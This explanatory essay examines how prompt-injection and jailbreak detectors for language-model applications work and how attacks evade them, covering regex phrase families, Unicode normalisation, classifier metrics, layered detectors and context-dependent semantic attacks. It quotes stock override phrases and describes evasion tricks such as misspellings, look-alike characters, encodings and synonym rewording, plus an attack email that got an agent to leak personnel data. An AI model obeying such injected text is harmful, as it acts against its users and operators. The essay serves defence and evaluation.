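# How attacks on language models evade text-based detection, and what a text-only defence can claim

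## What an attack detector does and what counts as evading it

A large language model is a program trained to answer questions and carry out instructions, with text as both its input and its output. Companies build these models into products that summarise email, search documents and operate other software. Much of the text the models read in these products comes from strangers, some of whom write it to take control of the model's behaviour. An attack detector is a component that reads an input before or after the model does and passes, flags or blocks it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a comparison of fifteen detectors, Liu (2026) calls this the easiest defence to deploy because it needs no change to the model or the software around it.

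### An email assistant and its attacker

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise her ten most recent messages. The software fetches the messages, adds them to her request and passes the combined text to the model, which writes the summary. The model can also send email by outputting a correctly formatted call to a tool, which is a function that the software runs outside the model. One of the ten messages is from an attacker and contains a request to send a confirmation to an outside address. If the model treats that request as an instruction, the assistant sends an email that the user never asked for. The detector examines each message before it reaches the model.

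For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built this assistant and opened it to the public as a contest. 839 participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases. An attempt succeeded only if the mailbox search retrieved the attacker's message, the detector let it through, and the model called the email tool with the right address and content.

The participants wrote prompt injections, which are instructions placed in content the model reads and meant to make it do something its user or operator (whoever runs the application) did not ask for. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the idea. A user's task consists of an instruction $s$ and some data $x$. The application joins the two strings, and the model $f$ returns $f(s \oplus x)$, where $\oplus$ stands for joining. An attacker who controls part of the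 data changes $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ but does not change $s$. The injection works if $f(s \oplus \tilde{x})$ accomplishes a task the attacker chose instead of the user's task. In the example, $s$ is the request for a summary and $\tilde{x}$ is the mailbox with one hostile message in it.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to how models take in text. Instructions and data arrive in a single stream of tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes language), and the model has no mechanism at run time for telling them apart.

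The hostile email is an indirect injection, because it reaches the model through outside content. A direct injection arrives in the user's own prompt, and its victim is usually the operator, as when a customer gets a support chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. Indirect injection scales better for the attacker. One poisoned document in a shared knowledge base can affect every user whose question retrieves it, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, and a detector that checks only what users type will miss the document.

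A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Liu and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by the task the model ends up doing. A jailbreaker wants the model to do the unsafe task in the prompt, while an injector wants it to do a different task, which may be as ordinary as sending a confirmation email. A filter that looks for dangerous subject matter will therefore miss many injections.

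Sources differ on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, includes it. Ahmed and colleagues leave most jailbreaks out of scope but count attempts to give the model a new persona as direct injections. Anyone comparing detectors said to stop "prompt injection" should check which attacks each was tested on.

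### From text to pass or block

In the notation of Liu and colleagues a detector is a function $h$ that returns 1 if it judges an input to be an attack and 0 otherwise. Many detectors first compute a score $r(x)$ and compare it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$h(x) = 1 \text{ if } r(x) \ge \tau, \quad h(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes a detector's score from the decision based on it. A detector can rank attacks above harmless prompts fairly well and still be unfit for use, because every threshold that catches enough attacks also blocks too many legitimate prompts.

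*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for attack detectors, describes the standard arrangement, in which the detector receives one string at a time, keeps no memory of earlier ones and has no information about what the model does afterwards. If someone spreads a payload (the part of an input that carries the attack) over several messages, the detector never receives it whole. Some systems allow more outcomes than pass and block. Ahmed and colleagues' system can also let an input through with a warning attached, or cut out the suspicious segment and forward the rest. After the model replies, a further check compares the reply with the operator's confidential instructions to catch leaks.

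The simplest way to build $h$ is a pattern list, a fixed set of phrases or regular expressions (formulas that each describe many similar strings). The detector marks an input as an attack if it matches any of them. Shire and Kim wrote such a list as a baseline for other detectors. Its patterns cover orders to override earlier instructions, attempts to extract the operator's instructions, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoded text. Pattern lists are easy to inspect and very fast. Pattern matching in Ahmed and colleagues' system took a median of 2.1 milliseconds per input.

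A trained classifier replaces the handwritten patterns with a rule learned from thousands of labelled examples. The simplest one in *PIDS-Bench* weighs single words and word pairs. Its strongest indicators of attack include "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system", which would also appear in any manual on computer security. Most detectors that developers can download today are small neural networks that process the whole sequence of words; those in Liu's comparison have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Their scores have no natural cut-off. When Shire and Kim trained the same network five times, changing only the random seed, the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

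The third kind of detector is a general-purpose language model used as a judge. Liu gave such a model the user's request and one piece of incoming text, asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and turned the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" into a score. Unlike a pattern list or an ordinary classifier, this judge takes the user's request into account, which matters because the same sentence can be a legitimate request in one conversation and an attack in another. However, the method requires running a much larger model on every input, and the verdict depends heavily on the question asked. In the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 judged whether a text should go on to a chatbot. It let through almost none of the injected texts but also rejected between 15% and 93% of the harmless ones, depending on the task. Two much smaller models,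 given Liu's more specific question, wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless outputs in a simulated customer-service setting.

### Getting past the detector and still working

Researchers used the term "evasion" for attacks on classifiers before language models became common. A 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the American standards agency, classes evasion as an attack on predictive AI and prompt injection as an attack on generative AI. When a detector sits in front of a language model, an attacker has to evade the detector and inject the prompt with the same text. An evasion is therefore an input $x$ that the detector passes, written $h(x) = 0$, and that has the attacker's intended effect on the model, written $G(x) = 1$.

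Suppose the attacker shuffles the letters of the hostile email until no word remains. The detector passes it, but the model can't find any instructions to follow either, and the summary mentions one garbled message. This doesn't count as evasion because the attack achieved nothing. Light misspelling can count, because the model may still recover the meaning of a phrase that the detector no longer recognises. To evade detection, an attacker needs text that the model can understand but the detector doesn't recognise as an attack.

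Counting an undetected message as evasion only if it also has an effect can greatly reduce the count. In the contest's main phase, the organisers recorded what the model did with every message, including those the detector caught. About 180,000 messages went undetected, and the model called the email tool for 7,200 of them, or 4%. Of the 183,000 that the detector caught, 34,000 triggered the tool, or about 19%. Abdelnabi and colleagues read this as a trade-off between staying hidden and getting the model to act. That seems broadly right, though some of the undetected messages were probably never serious attacks, so the gap may overstate how much disguise weakens an attack.

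The trade-off is not a law. Liu and colleagues tested a detector that places a small exercise with a known answer in front of the data and raises the alarm if the model fails to give the answer. In one pairing the user wanted grammar corrected and the attacker wanted the model to classify the mood of a different text. The detector missed 76% of the attacks that told the model to disregard its earlier task, and 92% of the missed ones worked. The joint rate follows from

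$$P(\text{pass and work}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{work} \mid \text{pass}),$$

which comes to about 70% here. In the contest the same product was under 1%, even though the detectors passed about half of all the messages. A figure for how often attacks pass says little about harm until someone has also measured what the passed attacks do.

### Four measures and one ambiguous name

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Also known as |
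|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | attacks that the detector catches | all attacks | true-positive rate |
| False-positive rate | harmless inputs that the detector flags | all harmless inputs | false-alarm rate |
| Evasion rate | attacks that the detector passes, whatever the model then does | all attacks | false-negative rate |
| Attack success rate | attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal in the whole system | all attempts | end-to-end success |

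The evasion rate is 1 minus recall. It also counts attacks that pass the detector but then fail, so it is at least as high as the share of true evasions. If the system blocks everything the detector flags, the evasion rate is also at least as high as the attack success rate.

Papers use "attack success rate" for both of the last two rows. Shire and Kim define attack success as getting past the detector, even if the input then has no effect on the model. That is sensible for studying a detector in isolation, but a success rate on their definition is an evasion rate. Ahmed and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final response serves the attacker's goal. They define "detection rate" as the share of attacks that don't succeed, so their chatbot has a detection rate of 28.6% even with every defence switched off. Those attacks failed on the model without being detected, and the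 same must be true of some unknown part of the 88.7% that they report for the full system.

What counts as a successful attack can differ even within one paper. Abdelnabi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 58% for GPT-4o, based on unauthorised tool calls when they replayed collected attacks on that model. This rate is not comparable with the figure of under 1% for contest submissions that cleared every stage.

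Recall, too, belongs to a detector and a set of attacks together. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in a given test. PIGuard, a classifier from 2025, then caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code questions, and 2.1% of those in the outputs of an agent's tools. (An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls.)

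False positives accumulate in such agents because a single flagged output can stop the whole task. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, including a routine confirmation that a password had changed. These flags would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. If each of $k$ outputs were flagged independently with probability $p$, the chance of a blocked task would be $1 - (1-p)^k$. A false-positive rate of 1% over twenty outputs would then block about 18% of harmless tasks.

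### When attacks are rare

Most messages are not attacks, and this changes what an alarm means. Take 1,000,000 messages of which 100 are attacks, and a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

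$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

A person reviewing the alarms would check about 106 for each real attack they found. Even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of just under 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to nearly 50%.

Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their best classifier, which looks excellent on a test set with about as many attacks as harmless prompts. The same detector's precision is 0.893 with nine harmless prompts to each attack, 0.431 with 99, and 0.070 with 999.

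For this reason, careful studies fix the false-positive rate at a low level and measure how many attacks the detector still catches. A limit of 1% has become common, though the example suggests that this is high for a busy mailbox. It is also hard to verify on small samples. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes a detector for agents with a narrow purpose, sets its threshold on 100 harmless queries, and one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless inputs used in the test, whereas an operator has to choose it before the traffic arrives. As the paper acknowledges, this favours the detectors.

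### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

All of these measures depend on where the attacks come from. A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks written before, or without regard to, the defence under test. Shire and Kim use a static set in which the attacker draws from six known types of injection, gets no feedback from the detector and does not adapt to it. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. The email contest used adaptive attackers. Participants knew in general terms how the defences worked, saw which stages each attempt had cleared, and faced no penalty for failure. The organisers then strengthened the defences and invited them to try again. Static sets are easy to run and repeat, and they let researchers compare detectors fairly on the same attacks. Liu, who also used static attacks, treats the resulting detection rates as upper bounds on what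 a detector would achieve against someone who targets it.

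## Pattern lists, phrase families and text clean-up

OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from developers' applications to models from many providers, offers a well-documented pattern list as a free filter. OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026) dates the filter to 10 April 2026. Customers switch it on themselves, and it runs before a request leaves OpenRouter.

OpenRouter built its patterns on OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention*, a public cheat sheet for developers, and on other sources. The cheat sheet gives four examples: an order to ignore previous instructions, a claim that the model is now in developer mode, the words "system override", and a demand to reveal the prompt. By July 2026, OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* listed 33 patterns in nine groups. The additions cover persona changes, a well-known family of jailbreaks, requests to switch off safety measures, and text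 that imitates the markers between speakers' turns.

### From raw text to a decision

Suppose a shop's support assistant runs behind this filter, and a customer writes "1gnore previous instructions", with the digit 1 in place of the first letter. OpenRouter uses the same misspelling as an example in its documentation.

The filter first collects the raw text. By default, OpenRouter scans the text parts of every message in the request, so an email fetched by a tool gets the same check as the customer's own words. It also scans the arguments of tool calls if they arrive as a string. It doesn't scan images, audio, files or certain provider-specific blocks that contain search results and documents. An operator whose application retrieves documents through such a block may wrongly believe that the filter covers them.

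Next, the filter normalises the text by making copies that replace disguised characters with their ordinary forms. It scans these copies alongside the original. This clean-up changes nothing in the message, because 1 is an ordinary digit.

The filter then checks the text in two passes. The first tries the exact patterns, which fail on "1gnore" because they all require the letter i. The second searches for word sequences that resemble an attack phrase but contain a misspelling. It allows each eligible keyword one edit (an extra, missing or wrong letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped) or a scramble of its middle letters. Since "1gnore" is one wrong character away from "ignore", the filter corrects the word, tests the corrected phrase against the exact patterns, and finds a match.

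Testing the corrected phrase keeps the filter from being stricter about typos than about correct spelling. No exact pattern covers "delete previous instructions", for example, so a misspelled version doesn't trigger this check either. Words that merely resemble a keyword, such as systemd (a Linux component), don't trigger it on their own.

A separate check looks for scrambled versions of eight single words: ignore, bypass, override, reveal, delete, system, prompt and instructions. A scramble keeps the first and last letters and shuffles the rest, and people and models can often still read the result. "Instructions" alone can be scrambled in 907,199 ways, but a program doesn't have to list them all, because it can compare the first letter, the last letter and the sorted middle letters. The typo "sytsem" matches "system" on all three, so if the check works as described, it will also flag some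 typos.

After matching, many detectors compute a score. OpenRouter's filter acts on any single match, which amounts to

$$h(x) = \max_j m_j(x),$$

where $m_j(x)$ is 1 if pattern $j$ matches and 0 otherwise. Whether to act at all is then the customer's choice. In flag mode the filter records the match and forwards the request unchanged. In block mode it rejects the whole request. In redact mode it replaces the matched words with a placeholder and forwards the rest. If several guardrails apply to one request, the strictest action wins.

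Redaction removes the phrase that cancels the earlier instructions but leaves whatever the attacker asks for in the next sentence. OpenRouter calls the whole mechanism "a filter, not a security boundary" and tells customers to keep authorisation and human approval at the point where tools run.

### Adding up weak signals

Raising an alarm on any match works only if each pattern is suspicious enough on its own. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a firewall that instead gives each category of pattern a weight. For example, a claim that the model has switched to an unrestricted mode has a weight of 0.5, and an appeal to an absent administrator's permission has a weight of 0.3. The score $s_i$ of a user message is the sum of the weights it triggers, capped at 1.

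The firewall then has to combine the messages of a conversation. An average would not work: if every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after two messages and still 0.5 after twenty, so a persistent attacker never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll takes the highest single score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(c-1) + \text{bonuses},$$

where $m$ is the share of messages with a match and $c$ is the number of different categories matched. The bonuses reward steadily rising scores and near-identical repetition, and the total again stops at 1. Four messages scoring 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with the two matches in different categories, come to $0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875$, and the firewall blocks the conversation. With the 0.5 alone, the total would be about 0.61 and the conversation would continue.

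On held-out conversations, this formula caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2%. The false alarms included role-play, stories with authority figures, and ordinary talk about switching a program to a different mode. The recall is probably inflated. Corll assembled nearly all of the attack conversations from sentences he had extracted using the firewall's own categories, so most of them contained the kind of phrase the patterns match. He also reports that the formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which used innocuous language throughout.

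Scores built from a few fixed weights also move in jumps. When Corll raised the factor for persistence from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because every fully persistent attack in the 0.3 categories reached the threshold of 0.7 at once. Such a detector has only a handful of distinct settings, so an operator cannot trade recall against false alarms smoothly.

A defence can also use a pattern match to lower a document's ranking rather than block it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines patterns with a measure of similarity to known injections and uses the result to rank retrieved documents. A pattern match takes 0.15 off a document's ranking score, which makes the document less likely to reach the model. A wrong match therefore does little harm, but a hostile document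 that still ranks high enough will get through.

### One hundred phrases from fourteen words

Nobody writes out every attack phrase by hand. The usual method is to take one phrase, such as "ignore previous instructions", and let each word vary over a list of alternatives. The result is a phrase family, which one regular expression can cover:

```
(ignore|disregard|forget|override|bypass)\s+
(previous|prior|earlier|above)\s+
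(instructions|rules|guidelines|constraints|directives)
```

The vertical bar means "or", and `\s+` stands for one or more spaces. Five verbs, four qualifiers and five nouns give $5 \times 4 \times 5 = 100$ phrases. OpenRouter's pattern for "ignore" has only one verb but covers more phrases. The verb is followed by an optional "all", either "previous" or "prior", an optional adjective from a list of fifteen, and one of five nouns in singular or plural, so a single line matches $2 \times 2 \times 16 \times 10 = 640$ phrases.

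Multiplying the lists makes a phrase family seem to cover more than it does. An attacker can evade it with one word that isn't in the lists. For example, "ignore previous guidance" matches nothing because "guidance" isn't among the five nouns, though a model would read it as the same order. If ten verbs, eight qualifiers and ten nouns would work, then each list holds half of the usable words, but the family covers only 100 of the 800 usable phrases, or 12.5%. Adding one word to every list raises the coverage to $6 \times 5 \times 6 = 180$ phrases, still under a quarter. These counts include only phrases in which a verb, a qualifier and a noun follow one another in that order.

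Adding "guidance" to the nouns closes the gap but also adds twenty new phrases, including "override previous guidance", as in "The new circular will override previous guidance on travel expenses." Adding "skip" to the verbs makes the pattern match "Experienced cooks can skip earlier instructions and start at step six." The original hundred phrases already include "override prior rules", which is common in drafting regulations. The pattern doesn't capture who is addressing whom, so it can't distinguish an order to the model from a report about something else.

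Short, common phrases block the most harmless text. The sample blocklist in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* includes "act as" and "you are now", which would block "Who will act as chair on Thursday?" and "You are now subscribed." OpenRouter's corresponding pattern is narrower and matches "you are now" only when words about lifted restrictions follow soon after. Some of its other patterns are still broad. Judging by the published expressions, one matches "What were your instructions to the electrician?" and another matches "show me the prompt for this week's essay". A bug report with a line that begins "System: Windows 11" also triggers a match.

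Customers can exempt phrases they know to be safe, but OpenRouter matches these exactly, ignoring only capitalisation, and allows no wildcards. Each exemption therefore covers a single wording, while one pattern can block hundreds. The documentation reports neither recall nor a false-positive rate. OpenRouter advises customers to start in flag mode and measure both the matches and the mistakes on their own traffic. Trained classifiers also over-block. In the release notes for its detection models, CrowdStrike claims fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words like "ignore" (Lapine, 2026).

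Long lists can also let a single hostile message stall the filter. Some regular-expression engines go back and try alternatives whenever a match fails, and with a badly written pattern the time this takes can grow much faster than the length of the message. MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy* avoids this by using a library whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

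### Many spellings of one phrase

Phrase families handle different words, but disguised spellings of the same words need a different treatment because there are far too many to list. "Ignore previous instructions" has 26 letters. If each letter had just one look-alike, the phrase would have $2^{26}$ spellings, about 67 million, that all look the same on a screen. Normalisation is a function $n$ that maps all of these spellings to one standard form. The detector then computes $h(n(x))$ instead of $h(x)$, so a single pattern covers them all.

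Most of the clean-up work concerns Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. Some characters are variants of others, such as the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting and the bold or script letters used in mathematics. The standard includes a table that maps these variants to plain letters, and a procedure called NFKC applies it.

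NFKC does not convert look-alike letters from other alphabets. The standard rightly keeps the Cyrillic і and the Latin i distinct because they belong to different scripts, so a detector needs its own table to map one to the other. OpenRouter's table is short and covers only letters that look identical to Latin ones. The filter also removes accents from Latin letters, so "ígnore" becomes "ignore".

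Invisible characters such as the zero-width space break a match when they stand inside a word. Deleting them restores the word, but deleting one that stands between two words joins the words together, and the match fails again. OpenRouter therefore makes one copy of the text with these characters deleted and another with them replaced by spaces. Its filter also decodes tag characters, an invisible duplicate of the basic Latin alphabet that models can read. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales use these characters too, so the filter can't treat every tag character as hostile and makes an exception for sequences with the shape of a flag.

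Finally, the filter decodes any passage in Base64 or hexadecimal and searches the result for keywords. Both are standard ways of writing arbitrary data in printable characters, and software routinely uses them for harmless purposes. The July version had six keywords: ignore, bypass, override, reveal, system and prompt. The filter also removes the spaces from text in which someone has put a space between all the letters, then runs the patterns again.

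### Where the clean-up stops

Each of these steps undoes a known disguise. OpenRouter's filter had three such checks when Moberg (2026) described it in *Guardrails* at the end of May, for scrambled letters, encodings and spaced-out letters, and OpenRouter's June documentation described the same three. OpenRouter later added handling for misspelled phrases, look-alike letters and invisible characters. Lapine's notes for CrowdStrike show similar maintenance, with better handling of emoji inside words, words split by slashes and dashes, and zero-width spaces.

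The disguises that matter are those the model can read but normalisation can't undo. The operator can find out which spellings normalisation restores by reading its few pages of code, but nobody has a list of the spellings the model can read. That set depends on the model's training data and can grow when the operator switches to a more capable model, so more disguises can get through if the filter stays the same.

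Trained classifiers have the same gap. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, found that character changes got attacks past five injection detectors at average rates of about 20% to 88%, depending on the detector. The lowest rate was for the second version of a classifier from the security company Protect AI, compared with 77% for the first version. Part of that improvement came from better detection of unaltered attacks, of which the first version missed about 62% and the second 16%. All these rates measure how often attacks got past the detector, not how often they then worked on the language model.

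The figures date from April 2025, and newer classifiers have appeared since. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) names PIGuard and Llama Prompt Guard 2, the successor to a Meta detector among the five. The 88% shouldn't be quoted as a current rate for detectors in general. The difference between Protect AI's two versions suggests that a developer can close much of a known gap by retraining.

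Clean-up can also cause problems for people who write in other scripts. Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep certain letters from connecting. Hindi writes most of its vowels as combining marks, the same broad class of characters as accents. A filter that stripped all of these and forwarded the result would send the model damaged text. OpenRouter avoids this by cleaning only the copies it scans, and according to its documentation, ordinary Russian, Greek or Japanese doesn't set off the Unicode checks. Folding accents still produces some odd matches. For example, a line that begins with "Systém:", the Czech word for "system", triggers the pattern for forged system messages. The English patterns don't catch an attack written in Czech, and character clean-up can't fix that.

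### The same patterns against different attacks

OpenRouter doesn't publish test results, but Munirathinam does for prompt-shield, an open-source detector of the same general kind. His single-author paper, last revised in July 2026, evaluates his own tool, but he releases the scripts and openly reports several bad results.

The core of prompt-shield is a set of 26 detectors, nearly all built from regular expressions. Munirathinam switched off the trained classifier and two newer components, then ran these patterns on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks he had not used to design them. The patterns caught 5,218 attacks, or 63.0%. The rates were 64.0% on 200 attacks built from the templates of Liu and colleagues, 55.2% on 5,968 attacks from the vulnerability scanner Garak, and 85.2% on 2,108 hostile tool outputs from the InjecAgent benchmark. Garak supplied 72% of the attacks, so the combined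 rate mostly reflects the result on Garak.

The detection rate depended more on the type of attack than on the benchmark. The patterns caught about 92% of explicit overrides, which tell the model to drop its instructions, and about 99% of attempts to extract private data, which tend to contain something conspicuous like an outside address or an account identifier. They caught about 37% of the subtle indirect injections, which read like an ordinary request without telling the model to ignore anything.

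Munirathinam describes this last figure as a ceiling of 35% to 45% for pattern matching on subtle injections. His own results for that class run from 11.7% to 75.4%, depending on the subset, so the figure looks more like an average over quite different attacks than a ceiling. Pattern matching is still limited on subtle injections, because it can't match an override phrase that isn't there.

He also ran the patterns on six further test sets, with and without a newer component, the alignment detector:

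| Test set | Attacks caught, patterns only | Attacks caught, with alignment | Harmless inputs flagged, patterns only | Harmless inputs flagged, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject sample | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | none in the set | none in the set |
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
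| NotInject | none in the set | none in the set | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| Munirathinam's synthetic documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The first two rows come from the same 26 detectors on the same settings. The detectors caught 97.8% of the attacks in a sample from Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, but only one attack in sixty in the test set from the company deepset. Munirathinam attributes the difference to wording, since most attacks in the contest sample are direct overrides and most in the deepset one are paraphrases. If prompt-shield had been tested only on the contest emails, it would have seemed nearly perfect. That sample also contains no harmless mail, so a detector that flagged every message would have scored 100% on it.

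AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Most of its prompts contain no injection, so the low catch in this row shouldn't count against the tool. But the patterns flagged more harmless tasks (56 of 176) than harmful ones (44). A request that combines an action verb with an administrative noun is enough to trigger them, and business agents routinely receive such requests.

### A table of synonyms, and an attacker who has read it

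Munirathinam designed the alignment detector to catch paraphrased attacks. He borrows the method from biology, where the Smith–Waterman algorithm finds similar stretches in two genetic sequences even after mutations have changed, added or removed some elements. In prompt-shield the elements are words. The detector aligns each input with each of 187 stored attack phrases, using a table of fifteen synonym groups. An exact word match adds 3 points to the score, a synonym from the same group adds 2, and an unrelated word or a gap subtracts 1.

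A perfect match with the stored phrase "ignore previous instructions" earns 9 points. If "disregard", "prior" and "directives" are in the right groups, an input with those three words earns 6, or 0.67 of the maximum, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.6. Adding three filler words between the original three lowers the score to $9 - 3 = 6$, so the detector catches that input as well. An ordinary phrase family would miss the padded phrase unless its author had allowed for filler.

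On the deepset prompts the number of attacks caught rose from 1 to 14. Munirathinam reports this as an increase in F1, a measure that combines precision with recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts attacks caught, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ attacks missed. With the patterns alone this is $2/61 \approx 0.033$, and with alignment it is $28/74 \approx 0.378$. An elevenfold rise sounds dramatic, but the detector still missed 46 of the 60 attacks.

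The synonym table also caused more harmless text to be flagged. On NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. Munirathinam gives the example "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration", in which "show" belongs to the same group as "reveal". On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, alignment added one correct detection and three false alarms. The table is in effect a phrase family that gives partial credit for synonyms, and here too each new synonym adds some risk of false positives.

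Munirathinam then used his own table to try to evade the alignment detector. He took twenty override phrases, nineteen of which the detector caught, and rewrote each with the same meaning but without any words from the fifteen groups. He used a program to check that no listed word remained. The detector caught none of the rewritten phrases. Any attacker can read the table, since prompt-shield is open source. He concludes that the detector shouldn't be the only defence against an attacker who has read it.

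The experiment is limited because Munirathinam wrote all twenty pairs himself and covered only one type of attack. Zero detections in twenty trials is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. He also didn't test whether the reworded orders still worked on a model, though they probably would, since they are plain English requests.

### Several detectors in a row

If one detector fails on rewording, another that relies on a different signal might catch what it misses. Prompt-shield tries this in several ways. One component compares the writing style of neighbouring passages, on the theory that an injected instruction has a different author from the rest of the document. It measures nine features, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, in overlapping windows of fifty tokens, and raises an alarm if two adjacent windows differ too much. It raises no alarm on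 texts shorter than a hundred tokens, because the measurements become unreliable.

Adding this style component to the patterns raised the number of attacks caught in the synthetic documents from 24 of 30 to all 30, with no false alarms. Munirathinam had built those documents himself, knowing what the component measures, and had written their injections in capitals amid calm business prose. He later generated fifty new business documents, thirty of them with injections in the same polite tone as the surrounding text. The style component caught none of the thirty and flagged two of the twenty clean documents, both wiki pages in which a bulleted list was followed by ordinary paragraphs.

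The pattern, alignment and style detectors together caught 22 of those 30. They found every attempt at data theft, role change and tool abuse, half of the instruction overrides, and one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. Munirathinam takes this as support for layering, since the other detectors still caught attacks when one failed. But the style detector contributed none of the 22 detections and apparently caused both false alarms, so the stack would probably have done better without it on these documents.

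He also ran a small test against an adaptive attacker. Twenty attacks stayed under the hundred-token limit, so the style component caught none of them. The full stack of 34 detectors, including a trained classifier that judges meaning, caught all twenty. Without the classifier, it caught fourteen. The classifier flagged all twenty by itself, so the other detectors added nothing to the total. The result without the classifier is more informative, because the pattern and alignment components caught attacks designed to avoid the style component.

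These twenty inputs targeted only the style component, and they still contained blunt override wording. Munirathinam has not reported running the full stack on a separate set of twenty, the synonym rewordings that had defeated the alignment detector. Even detecting 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%. He plans a larger study in which the attacker targets each layer in turn, which would test more directly whether layers can solve the problem.

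Another component monitors the source of the inputs rather than their text. It keeps a running average of how often each source sends inputs that score just below the alarm threshold, as an attacker would when searching for a wording that passes. After enough near misses, it lowers the threshold for that source. In Munirathinam's demonstration, ten inputs scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.70 and passed. The filter then blocked an eleventh from the same source, although it scored only 0.63. An input with the same score from a different source passed, as intended, because one user's probing should not lower the threshold for others. The protection therefore depends on the operator recognising when two accounts belong to the same person.

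## Attacks that contain no attack phrase

Munirathinam reworded twenty override phrases to get around his own synonym table. Each paraphrase still told the model to drop its instructions, so a person would recognise it as an attack even without context. A semantic attack contains no such command. It is harmful because of what it asks for in its context, which includes who sent it, what the user wanted and what the model can do. For example, "Please send the updated supplier list to the address below" is an ordinary sentence, but it is an attack if the address belongs to a fraudster.

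Better modelling of meaning helps detect paraphrased attacks, because their meaning is still recognisable as an attack. It helps much less with semantic attacks, whose meaning is as ordinary as their wording.

### One sentence from two senders

Suppose an office assistant that can edit personnel files receives the sentence "Please file the attached record under Maria Lopez and mark it as verified." The assistant should comply if the user's employer sent it, but the same sentence is an attack if a stranger sent it with a forged certificate. A detector that receives only the sentence $x$ computes the same value $h(x)$ in both cases, so it must either block the employer's request or allow the stranger's.

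Say the sentence arrives 1,000 times, ten of them from strangers. Passing every copy misses ten attacks, and blocking every copy rejects 990 legitimate requests. Flagging at random doesn't help. If the detector flags the sentence with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid x, \text{attack}) = P(\text{flag} \mid x, \text{harmless}) = p,$$

so on this sentence recall always equals the false-positive rate. A larger model or more training data can't change that, because the two inputs are identical.

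A detector can still learn from training how often a kind of request is an attack. Hardly any legitimate email contains a request for an assistant to send passwords to an outside address, so a detector can block that request whoever sent it. This gives attackers a reason to choose requests that the victim's colleagues make every day.

### An email about office business

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) contains a real attack email that outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email opens with a pleasantry and mentions restructuring documents that the recipient supposedly raised at a meeting the week before. It then lists three tasks. Two are ordinary chores, finishing some job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department, and the other concerns an employee's name and address. Further down, the email claims that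 the recipient's assistant has permission to process such records and should submit the details to a compliance system at a location it supplies.

In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one user prompt, which asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on the user's process for new employees. The post doesn't give the number of attempts or a rate for other prompts. This prompt suited the attacker because it sent the agent looking for the exact topic the email covered.

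A detector could learn to flag that the email tells the recipient what the assistant should do and claims an authority that nobody has confirmed. But to be sure the email was an attack, a reader would have to know whether the meeting took place, whether the recipient had asked for the documents, and whether the company had approved that compliance system. OpenAI compares the task to detecting "a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

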